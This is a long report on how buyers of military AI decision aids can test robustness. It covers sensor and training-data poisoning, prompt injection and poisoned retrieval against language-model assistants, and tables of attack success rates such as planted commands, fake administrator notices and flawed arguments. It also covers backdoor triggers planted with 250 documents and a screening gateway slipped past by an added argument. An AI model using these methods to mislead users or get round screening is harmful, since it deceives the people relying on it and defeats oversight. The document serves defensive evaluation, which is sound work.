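Most published tests stop before the attacker adapts. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), which involved Australia's defence research organisation, studied an agent that protects a critical server on an emulated network of 100 computers. The agent receives a yes-or-no report on whether each computer is compromised. It can then isolate or reconnect a computer, or move the server. Without interference, it learned to save the server and keep 82 computers connected.

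The attack poisoned the agent's training data by inverting binary reports of whether computers were compromised. At each step the attacker could report up to two healthy computers as compromised and two compromised ones as healthy. The attacker could see about half of the network. Without access to the agent, the attacker trained a substitute model and chose the false reports that made the substitute least likely to take its best action. In the strongest version, the attacker captured the server in almost 100% of experiments.

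The defence tries to undo the flips. For each training example, it looks for the reports whose reversal would make the agent's preferred action look most valuable, reverses them, and trains the agent on the result. This reduced the capture rate to less than 30% on average. It helped even when the defenders assumed the wrong number of false reports, and it usually did little harm when there was no attack. However, it made training much slower.

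The attacker did not change his method in response to the defence. An attacker who knew the rule could presumably look for false reports that the defence would "correct" in the wrong direction, but nobody tested this. A defence can also be unintentionally tuned to one set of test conditions. One that the researchers had proposed a year earlier did not work well once they changed the set-up and limited what the attacker could see.

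They also found that more corruption does not always do more damage. When the attacker could choose which of six healthy computers to misreport, one false report of each kind per step did more damage than two of each, probably because the smaller number per step was spread over more training steps. A tester who tries only the maximum number of false reports per step could miss this.

Researchers mean different things by an "adaptive" attacker, depending on what the attacker adapts to. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that sits between traffic sensors and the signal controller, using simulations based on real traffic from Jinan and Hangzhou. When readings look suspicious, the defence replaces them with an estimate of the actual traffic, based on recent readings and patterns learned in other cities.

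Some attackers only add random noise. Others query the controller and then choose, within a fixed limit, the false readings that most change its decision or lead to the worst expected result. In one Jinan test with the second kind of attacker, the average trip took 521 seconds with no defence, 388 with an earlier defence and 286 with the new one. Across all the attacks, trips took an average of 6.77% less time with the new defence than with the earlier one.

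Li and colleagues call attackers who query the controller "adaptive", but their formulas aim the false readings at the controller alone and leave out the layer that repairs them. The results therefore apply to an enemy who has studied the controller but does not know about that defence.

### Inputs that the tester left clean

A test can also make a system look more reliable than it is by corrupting only some of its inputs. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier for crop insurance in Kenya, where farmers photograph their maize with their phones. A first model separates healthy crops from damaged ones and passes the damaged ones to an "expert" model, which decides whether drought or weeds caused the damage. Many military systems also use a quick first look followed by a specialised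 classifier.

Hagbe and colleagues added random noise to images to imitate a cheap camera and did not simulate an attacker. In the main robustness test, they added the noise only to the first model's images. The expert still received clean images, so its score necessarily stayed at exactly 0.877. They acknowledge this and ran another experiment in which the noise reached the expert. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

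| Expert model's F1 score | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two classes | 0.932 | 0.745 |
| Drought | 0.893 | 0.570 |
| Weeds | 0.971 | 0.920 |

Drought accounts for only about a fifth of the damaged crops, and it suffered far more than weeds. The average hides much of this. (The clean average also differs from the 0.877 in the main test, so a reader should compare scores only within one experiment.)

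A simpler design, in which a single model did the whole job, handled noisy images better: its score on drought fell from 0.877 to 0.802. Splitting the task protected the expert when its images were clean but left it more exposed when they were noisy. The value of the two-stage design therefore depends on how well the operator can protect the second input. If both military models use the same camera, there may be no separate second input to protect.

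Noise on the first model's images also raised the share that it passed to the expert from 86% to 97%, and the model missed even fewer damaged crops than before. Hagbe and colleagues regard this as a safe way to fail, since a missed claim hurts a farmer more than an unnecessary review does. But the expert cannot answer "healthy". The share of healthy crops that the first model recognised fell from 46% to 11%, so the system would diagnose drought or weeds in the other 89%. The equivalent on a warship would be to pass friendly aircraft to a model that can only choose between types of missile.

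In the traffic study, Li and colleagues assume that a separate detector has already flagged the bad readings, and they apply their repair to every attacked reading. If a real detector caught 70% of false readings, the repair could help with at most 70% of them, and false alarms would cause it to alter some good readings too. A buyer should test the detector and the repair together.

When the researchers simulated lost sensors, the system also had information about which readings were missing. Handling known gaps is much easier than finding a sensor that gives false readings. The same is true of their test on real data, which used an hour of readings from twelve roadside detectors, six of which they had switched off.

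They also ran the hardware for just over nine hours at a real junction, with radars and a commercial signal controller. The system had a decision available in 99.79% of the one-second cycles. They timed the repair step separately and estimated that all the processing, including repair, would take about 38 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the defence is fast enough, but nobody attacked the sensors during the run.

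### What to compare a defended system with

Vendors usually compare a defended system with an undefended one, or with a competitor's defence. A buyer should also compare it with the simplest fallback. For traffic lights, this is a fixed timetable, which uses no sensors and so is unaffected by sensor failures. The next table gives the average trip time in seconds for one of the controllers Li and colleagues tested, with half the sensors at each junction lost.

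| Traffic data | Fixed timetable | Controller without defence | Controller with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 1,060 | 432 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 1,210 | 912 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 1,110 | 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 1,187 | 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 783 | 350 |

The defence shortened trips in all five cases, by more than half in four of them, but in Jinan 2 the timetable was still more than twice as fast. Across all three controllers, the undefended versions did worse than the timetable in all 15 comparisons, and the defended versions did worse in six. In those six, a monitor that switched to the timetable when sensors failed would have done better than the defence. The researchers report an average improvement of 12.75% over the earlier defence for lost sensors, but that figure does not compare the new defence with the timetable.

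In a few tests, the defence gave worse results than leaving the readings alone. Under one kind of random noise, it lengthened the average trip in Jinan 1 from 321 to 335 seconds. The difference is small, but a defence that always runs can do harm, so the buyer should ask for the cases in which it did.

A comparison can also be unfair to the competing method. Fang and colleagues compared their first check with an older method when 40 of 50 sensors were corrupt, and the older method's error was more than two million times larger. The researchers acknowledge that the older method was designed for attacks on only a few sensors, so the ratio mostly reflects the choice of test.

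*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales et al., 2025) describes robots that assessed mock casualties in a DARPA competition. The terrain and conditions often caused sensors to fail, but there was no adversary. The team used separate models to detect bleeding, breathing trouble and wounds, then fused the outputs using rules from three emergency-medicine experts. One rule was that an amputated leg almost always means severe bleeding.

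Fusion raised the robot's correct assessments from 25 to 96 out of 180, or from 14% to 53%. This is an impressive field result for rules that needed no training data. But wrong assessments also rose, from 30 to 75, because the robot often gave no answer without fusion but answered 95% of the time with it, and only 56% of those answers were right. Testers should count wrong answers and blanks separately, because a medic who sees a blank knows that somebody has to look at the patient, while a wrong answer gives no such warning.

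The results cover two missions. The team left out a third because a hardware failure prevented consistent data collection. That is understandable in research, but an acceptance test should include that mission, since hardware also fails in service.

An enemy might exploit the fusion step, which treated each separate model's answer as certain because the models gave no confidence levels. One false report of an amputation could push the estimated chance of severe bleeding above 80%, even if the patient was unhurt. Rusiecki and colleagues did not test deliberate false reports, so their result supports a claim about missing data but is little evidence of how the design would perform under attack.

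### How laboratory access compares with an enemy's

Each of these experiments gives the same system the same data with and without the corruption, so the corruption almost certainly causes any rise in error. It is harder to say how often the same thing would happen in a war.

Laboratory attackers often know or control more than an enemy would. The informed attacker in the position-tracking study knew the exact limits of the check, the traffic attackers could query the controller, and Humphreys's team was aboard the yacht. Such access makes a defence's success more convincing, but if the defence fails, the buyer still has to judge whether an enemy could get the same access.

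Secrecy may protect a system less than it seems to. In the network study, the attacker never saw the agent he was attacking and trained a substitute on the part of the network he could see. Attacks based on the substitute also worked against agents that used a different learning algorithm. Han and colleagues concluded that keeping the model secret is not an effective defence. However, the attack was stronger when the attacker could see half of the network instead of a third, so hiding part of the network still has some value.

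Laboratory tests also impose limits that an enemy would ignore. The network attacker could falsify only a few reports at each step, and the traffic attackers had to keep each false reading within a set distance of the true one. An enemy might also jam one sensor, spoof another and break into the server that fuses their data. None of these experiments tested such a combination.

### Red teams

A red team plays the enemy and can change its approach whenever a defence stops it. In 2023 the National Academies recommended that the US Air Force use red teams to find attacks on its AI systems, and that its testers then check every system against those attacks.

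At the time, the Air Force tested mainly against written requirements. The National Academies judged that such tests could reveal an attack that pushed performance below the required level on data the developers had not used. They might miss an attack that affects only a few cases. If an aid must identify 90% of aircraft and normally identifies 95%, an enemy could make it fail on every aircraft of a type that accounts for 3% of the traffic, and the aid would still pass.

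The National Academies also warned against concentrating on exotic attacks. They thought ordinary break-ins to software and networks might be the larger risk, and that strong cyber defence would stop many attacks on the model. But an enemy who cannot get into the network can still use camouflage and decoys. The Academies expected attacks on AI to evolve as quickly as network attacks had in the early 2000s, which means any list of known attacks will soon be out of date.

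Since then, the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual has required live fire testing to cover data poisoning and evasion. A month later, DARPA announced the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, which is to set up an AI red team as a model for others.

According to ExecutiveGov, the team is to assess autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA wanted contractors to survey, select and build techniques for physical attacks, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. One contractor would combine these into a toolkit that later red teams in the department and other agencies could use. DARPA also wanted a process that could continue as a regular part of operational testing.

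SABER's team is meant to attack a whole system and the pipeline engineers use to develop and deploy it, whereas GARD's tools mostly test a model and its defences. SABER could therefore reveal combined attacks that laboratory studies leave out, but its launch notice describes the programme's aims, not what the team has found. The notice names autonomous vehicles and aircraft, so the buyer of a decision aid may have to ask for the toolkit or hire a similar team.

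A red team's failure to break a system is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. In practice, the attempts are rarely independent, because the team learns from each one. The buyer should therefore ask how long the team had, what it knew about the defence, and whether it tried again after the vendor fixed what it found.

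## Experiments with false text and poisoned data in language-model assistants

A red team may be able to deceive an assistant built on a language model just by writing something the assistant will read, whereas deceiving a radar requires changing what the radar measures. The model receives the user's request and the documents it has to summarise as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from evidence. A planted document can therefore carry instructions as well as false evidence, while a faulty radar can supply only false evidence.

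Suppose an analyst asks a language-model assistant which enemy air-defence batteries have moved this week. The enemy could plant false content, such as a report that one battery is still in barracks, which could also fool a human reader. Or the enemy could use prompt injection, adding a line to a dull report about fuel deliveries that tells the assistant not to mention that battery. A human reader would notice the line and wonder who wrote it, but the assistant may follow the instruction.

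An enemy can also plant false text before a user asks the assistant a question. Many assistants search a store of documents and pass the best matches to the model. In poisoned retrieval, the enemy gets documents into that store, or onto a website that the assistant searches, so that they turn up when somebody asks about a certain subject. Poisoned training data has a longer-lasting effect, which stays in the model even after the text is gone.

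| Form | What the enemy has to reach | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| False content | One report that the assistant reads | Correcting or deleting the report |
| Prompt injection | One report that the assistant reads | Deleting the report and undoing anything the assistant did because of it |
| Poisoned retrieval | The store or website that the assistant searches | Cleaning the store and checking earlier answers that drew on it |
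| Poisoned training | The data from which the model learns, often long before the buyer sees the model | Retraining or replacing the model |

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has already tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda by way of the open web, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Atlantic Council's forensic research lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. A citation doesn't show that an answer was false, or whether the text reached the model through training or search. But the Pentagon offers its staff commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform, and those models learn partly from public text.

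### A person's word against a sensor's numbers

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested what language models do when a person contradicts a sensor. In their opening example, a smartwatch's motion readings indicate that the wearer is walking, but he writes that he is sitting at his desk. They gave 576 such conflicts to four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, using four datasets covering physical activity, smart homes and health. Each question had four possible answers, including the correct one, which always matched the sensor, and one that matched the user's false claim.

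On physical activity, the models chose the user's answer in 88.8% to 100% of cases and the correct answer in at most 1.6%. Larger models had the same problem as smaller ones.

The models ignored the sensor most when its data was a list of raw numbers, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801, and less when the data was closer to ordinary language. The datasets also differed in subject, so format may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models and found that the numbers barely changed the internal values that determine the answer. When they shifted those values in the direction their theory predicted, 80.2% of the wrong decisions changed, compared with fewer than 0.4% for shifts in random directions. So the readings probably had little effect on the decision, rather than being weighed against what the user said and rejected.

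The researchers' repair reduces the influence of the user's claim inside the model. The model had almost always been wrong on physical activity, and the repair raised its accuracy to between 21.9% and 27.5%, about the same as the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. The repair did better than asking the model to reason step by step or translating the readings into words.

This matters for a mistaken expert because experts report in sentences. On the warship, the operator's entry that the last friendly aircraft has landed is in plain English, while the radar track is a row of numbers. A majority vote would give the operator one vote in three, but a language model might in effect let his entry decide the result alone, even when he is honest and there has been no attack.

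A buyer can test for this with 100 cases in which the expert is wrong and the sensor is right, and 100 in which the expert is right and the sensor is wrong. An assistant that always follows the expert would score 0% on the first set and 100% on the second, and the average of 50% would look like ordinary inaccuracy. The buyer should then repeat the cases with the sensor's finding written as a sentence, and again with no expert. If the assistant cannot interpret the sensor readings even without an expert's opinion, the vendor needs to put a conventional classifier between the sensor and the language model. The models in this study are far smaller than the largest commercial ones, so the buyer has to run the test on the actual product.

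### Arguments work almost as well as orders

The most detailed recent measurements of planted text concern fast decision models, which read a text and a question and return a probability, a choice from a list or a grade rather than prose. Software can use them to sort incoming reports or to screen what another model reads. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the best known of these models, TypeSafe's commercial model Jev, with 862 questions and twelve kinds of edit. Another language model worded most of these edits and improved them after seeing how Jev's probabilities changed.

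The table gives the share of Jev's correct decisions that became wrong for seven of the twelve.

| What the attacker added or changed | Correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A command to ignore the task and give a chosen answer | 92.0% |
| A notice that claimed to come from an administrator | 86.1% |
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| Somebody's opinion or wish about the answer | 57.5% |
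| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| A reworded sentence | 8.0% |

The third row is the most worrying for a buyer, because a flawed argument contains no instruction and so a filter that screens for instructions won't catch it. An enemy might plant a memo that reasons badly from true facts, for instance by claiming that a silent transponder proves an aircraft is hostile.

These figures are more reliable than many attack results because Hu and colleagues controlled for three sources of error. They discarded 28% of the edited questions because the edit might have changed the correct answer. They counted only questions that Jev had answered correctly before the attack. They also sent the unchanged questions again, and Jev got only 0.17% of those wrong. *DecisionRobust* (2026), another test of Jev, likewise found that raw success rates can exaggerate the harm when nobody checks that the correct answer is still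 the same. A buyer should ask a vendor or red team for all three controls.

One weakness is that 586 of the 862 reference answers were Jev's own stable answers, which probably inflates its 92.9% accuracy on clean questions. Other language models did agree with nearly all of those 586. The problem matters less for the attack tests, which measure whether an answer changes.

Changing the order of the evidence also caused errors. On questions that needed several facts, 72% of the answers that had been correct became wrong when the evidence was put in the worst order a search could find, though only 25 questions qualified for this test. A tester can shuffle an assistant's documents with very little effort.

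### The figure for one opinion sentence

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) credits Hu and colleagues with finding that adding one opinion sentence reverses 12% of predictions and pushes 38% of confident ones below 0.8 confidence. Neither number is among the main results of the paper he cites. The closest are 13.1%, the success rate of a single attempt, and 41.3%, the share of confident answers that fell below 0.8. Both combine different kinds of edit, whereas the figure for opinions is 57.5% after up to 96 attempts.

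*JevOut* (2026) measured something closer to the claim. In a search of 64 calls to the model, adding one sentence changed 41.5% of 508 initially correct decisions to wrong answers. A buyer who wants a number for a requirement should take it from one of these two papers and state the number of attempts with it.

### How many attempts the enemy gets

The number of attempts affects the results more than almost anything else. On the same sample of 465 attacks, Hu and colleagues succeeded 13.1% of the time with a single proposal and 43.2% with a full search. Planted commands worked about a quarter of the time on the first attempt. Successful commands and arguments took a median of 24 queries.

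*JevBreak* (2026) reports results for a current general-purpose model as well as for specialised ones. Its attack used at most 256 calls per question to search for changes that would make a system give a chosen wrong answer.

| System | Accuracy on 240 clean records | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 39.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 1.7% |

A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 calls, depending on the system, and attacking all seven systems in the study cost $32.27. Sixty calls spread over a day would look like ordinary traffic, so limiting the number of calls may not stop an attacker.

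Both studies measured decisions with a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how often an assistant would follow a planted instruction while writing a ten-page intelligence summary. To measure that, the buyer needs to test the assistant on writing such summaries.

They also assume that the attacker can query the target. An enemy who plants a document for an assistant on a classified network cannot watch the result and try again, but he can practise on a model he has bought or downloaded. Hu and colleagues tested this by sending the edits they had developed against Jev to eight openly available models, once each. Between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions became wrong. This range is a better starting estimate for a closed network than the single-attempt figure or the full-search results.

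The enemy can also plant more than one document. If each had an independent 13.1% chance of success, 20 documents would have a 94% chance of at least one success. In practice the chances would be less independent, since a model that ignores one planted command will often ignore a similar one.

Vendors often propose that software should act only on confident answers and send the rest to a person. Hu and colleagues tested this with a confidence threshold of 0.8. Without an attack, 99.4% of Jev's confident, correct answers were above the threshold. Under attack, 58.7% stayed above it and 23.5% of these were wrong, so the software would have acted wrongly on 13.8% of attacked requests (0.587 × 0.235). Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts that to about 3%, but a person then has to handle 62% of the requests. An enemy who cannot change an answer could still lower its confidence and overload staff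 with reviews.

### A trigger planted in training

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how much text an enemy would have to plant before a model learns from it. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words.

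Models of every size learned from 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning them took no more documents. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

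The trigger made the model produce gibberish rather than a plausible false recommendation, so an analyst would at least know that something was wrong. The result therefore shows that an enemy could mount an availability attack, making an assistant useless at a chosen moment. Making it omit one unit from an otherwise good summary is harder, and this experiment does not show how many poisoned documents that would take.

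Souly and colleagues also planted two subtler triggers. One made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The other, planted in the examples used for fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task), made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The fine-tuning result is closer to what worries a defence buyer, because the triggered answers were fluent and served a purpose. A vendor who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand military examples should therefore be able to say who wrote each one.

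Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, but how much depended on how the researchers had planted it, so a buyer can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

ExecutiveGov reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size". The study behind that claim tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are probably much larger. Its results don't suggest that larger models would need more documents, but nobody has published a test of this.

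### Looking for hidden triggers

Random trials are unlikely to trigger a backdoor, so testers need other methods to find one. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for work on such methods through its TrojAI programme.

A detector can look for traces of poisoning in the model's parameters or search for an input that changes the model's behaviour across many unrelated cases. Both approaches raise false alarms, partly because some unpoisoned models also have inputs that act like triggers.

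Buyers need a rough estimate of how common backdoors are to interpret a detector's score. Suppose one in 100 of the models on offer has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 with backdoors and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. A flagged model would then have only about a 15% chance of having a backdoor, so the buyer would need further tests before rejecting it. A model that passed would have about a 0.1% chance, down from 1% before the test.

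That reduction is worthwhile if the enemy has not checked his work against the same detector. The buyer should also ask what kind of models the detector was tested on. Success on small image classifiers is weak evidence that it will work on a large language model, where the trigger could be any phrase in any language.

### Groups of models with a corrupted member

Some vendors have several language models discuss a question and agree on an answer, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an attacker makes models in such a group argue plausibly for wrong answers. Five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, discussed multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, computing and security.

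| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 83.3% |
| Five models, no attack | 88.4% |
| Five models, under attack | 76.3% |
| Five models, under attack, with the researchers' defence | 85.4% |

Under attack, the group of models did worse than one model alone, just as a three-sensor vote with one inverted sensor does worse than one normal sensor. Unlike a faulty sensor, which cannot change what the other sensors report, a corrupted model can cause the others to abandon a correct answer during discussion. Buyers should therefore compare the group's answers after discussion with a vote in which each model answers separately.

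The five-member group was right 88.4% of the time. If each member were right 83.3% of the time and their errors were independent, a simple majority would be right 96.4% of the time. The gap suggests that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Wu and colleagues find the corrupted members by having a separate language model judge whether each message supports, contradicts or hardly affects the reply that follows. They then work backwards from the final answer to calculate how much each member contributed, and cut off any member whose contribution differs greatly from the others'. The method identified corrupted members more than 90% of the time and added less than 10% to the running time.

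However, the defence needs an honest majority, like the voting methods for sensors, because a member stands out only if most of the others behave differently. An attacker could also target the judging model. Wu and colleagues tested five existing kinds of attack, including one that copied another member's answer with small changes of meaning, but none was designed to defeat this defence.

### Defences a buyer can check

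**Provenance labels** record where each document came from and who has changed it. According to ExecutiveGov, 2025 guidance from US and allied cyber agencies recommended verifying provenance when collecting data. A tester can check that every document in the store has a label, then add some with missing or forged labels and see whether the system rejects them. The assistant should also show the source beside each claim, so an analyst can see when six reports all repeat one website. But provenance labels only identify who wrote a report, not whether it is accurate, so they would not have exposed the operator's mistaken entry on the warship.

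Separating data from instructions is the most direct defence against prompt injection. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three published designs. StruQ sends instructions and data through separate channels to a specially trained model. SecAlign trains a model to prefer legitimate instructions to injected ones. CaMeL keeps untrusted text from controlling the program and limits how the system may use its tools.

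A buyer can test a language-model assistant by putting a harmless instruction into 200 documents, such as one to end the summary with a certain word, and counting how often the word appears in the assistant's summaries. If it never appears, the true rate at which the assistant follows the instruction could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The tester should then vary the wording, because the result applies only to the wording tested.

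Separation doesn't stop a bad argument. In the study by Hu and colleagues, two of the open models compare texts for similarity and follow no instructions at all. Added background, opinions and flawed arguments still made 57.5% and 54.4% of their correct decisions wrong. (Both models were right only about half the time to begin with, so these rates come from fewer questions.)

A vendor may instead offer a second model that screens documents for planted instructions. Roitman cites a detector with 94.2% accuracy. If it were equally accurate on clean and planted documents, it would wrongly flag about 58 clean documents in a set of 1,000 that included one planted document. A screening model can also be fooled. Hu and colleagues tested this on Agentgateway, an open-source gateway that uses Jev to block harmful requests when their score reaches 2. The gateway blocked one request that scored 2.5.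 After the researchers added an argument that the request was harmless, it scored about 1.8 and got through in all three trials.

**Limited permissions** are the easiest defence to verify, because an engineer can list what the assistant can do and try everything that should be forbidden. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which planted text made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. An assistant with no way to send data out could not have leaked it. But an assistant that is only allowed to answer questions can still give a false summary, and the danger then depends on how much its users rely on it.

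Cross-checking works only if it uses a source that the enemy has not reached. Asking a second language model may not be enough. Roitman describes a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev and other language models graded the same material, and the others repeated about 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes. Independent errors would have matched only about half the time.

Checking against the original record is more promising. Dong and colleagues studied software in which language models prepare the facts and the question for Jev and then interpret its answer. They changed the work of one of these models at a time. In one test, a binary inversion, the software treated "yes" as approval, but the altered question asked whether to withhold permission. Jev correctly answered yes, and the software approved somebody it should have refused, even though every source was right.

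Three checks stopped the changes that the researchers tried. They compared the extracted facts with the protected record, the question with its intended meaning, and the answer with the current request. Each study used only about a dozen invented cases, and the check on extracted facts also rejected some correct decisions. For the warship's aid, the equivalent would be a fixed program that compares each factual claim in the assistant's summary with the radar log and the flight schedule, and marks any claim it cannot match. The tester should also measure how often the program marks true claims, because a crew that sees too many false warnings will stop reading them.

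## Trials with human operators

Most of the defences described so far ultimately depend on a person. The monitor hands control back to a commander, or the software passes its doubtful answers to an analyst. A buyer can measure how often these people catch a wrong recommendation, but few experiments have done so in a military setting, and none of those described below included a corrupted sensor.

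### Two kinds of error and how to measure them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations (errors of commission) or fail to act because the aid gave no alert (errors of omission). The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an aid's correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the crew of USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion.

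Each tendency has a simple measure:

- The wrong-acceptance rate is the number of wrong recommendations that people accept, divided by the number of wrong recommendations they receive.
- The right-refusal rate is the number of right recommendations that people refuse, divided by the number of right recommendations they receive.

A buyer needs both measures, because an operator can get a perfect score on one by accepting everything and on the other by refusing everything. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for them. The table shows three invented operators who must choose between "friendly" and "hostile".

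| Operator | Wrong-acceptance rate | Right-refusal rate | Correct decisions when 20% of advice is wrong | Correct decisions when 50% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Checks the advice | 30% | 15% | 82% | 77.5% |
| Ignores the advice and is right 75% of the time | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The first two operators look almost equally good in ordinary conditions. The difference between them appears only when corrupted inputs make more of the advice wrong, so a trial with clean inputs would not show it.

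### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more.

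After most of the ten answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change his answer. The researchers randomised whether this advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. How readily they followed the algorithm depended on their background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

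However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, since half of the advice was meant to be right. A figure in the appendix comes closer to measuring automation bias, because it covers cases where the algorithm led people to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Among participants who had done badly during practice, only about 50% of these changes were corrections for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot.

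On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right (53%), little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has no basis for rejecting bad advice, so these results may be weak evidence about trained operators.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

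The cadets switched to the algorithm's answer in an estimated 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be between 4.4% and 12.1%.

These figures understate how often people ended up agreeing with wrong advice, because a participant whose first answer already matched the wrong advice had no need to switch. Suppose an operator receives 100 wrong recommendations, has already made the same mistake on 20 of them, and switches to the wrong answer on another 8. His switching rate is 8%, but he acts on 28% of the wrong recommendations. A tester should report both numbers.

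The experiment gives a usable rate for accepting wrong advice but no reliable rate for refusing right advice. Kahn and colleagues put algorithm aversion, meaning refusal of right advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that it was much more common than accepting wrong advice. Those percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was wrong. The cadets had 516 such rounds, so about 258 should have come with right advice. The researchers count 229 refusals, which would mean cadets refused 89% of the right advice they received. More probably, the count includes rounds in which cadets sensibly kept a first answer that the advice agreed with.

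Wrong advice occurred at random in both experiments. An adversary would choose the cases that people are least able to check, such as the harder rounds, where one identifying feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left those rounds out, since nobody can fairly blame a participant for missing an error he could not see. Their 8.3% therefore applies only to errors that a careful person could have caught.

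The advice was also wrong about half the time, a far higher error rate than any force would accept in a product it bought. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may therefore do worse on the next bad one than these cadets did.

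### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has used working operators and more realistic tasks in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first, in April 2025, brought together US and Canadian operators with software developers from industry and the Air Force, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

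**DASH 2** took place in summer 2025. Six company teams and one Air Force team built tools that match weapons to targets, and crews with these tools competed against crews without them. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also quotes his warning that not all the options were viable. He gave the example that the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

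Official figures for this trial differ. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team, as saying the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Claude's figures work out at 120 times faster and about three times as many solutions. The two officers may have been describing different tasks or tools, so a buyer should not quote any of these ratios without knowing what it measures.

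The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, said the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, about 90 options per problem would be invalid, and an officer would need 50 minutes to check all 300 at ten seconds each. Since the software ranked its options, a trial should report how many of the top few were valid.

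**DASH 3** followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators and seven development teams. The task was to plan whole courses of action, such as how a bomber should approach a target and what support it needs. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that software produced plans in under a minute and was "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid.

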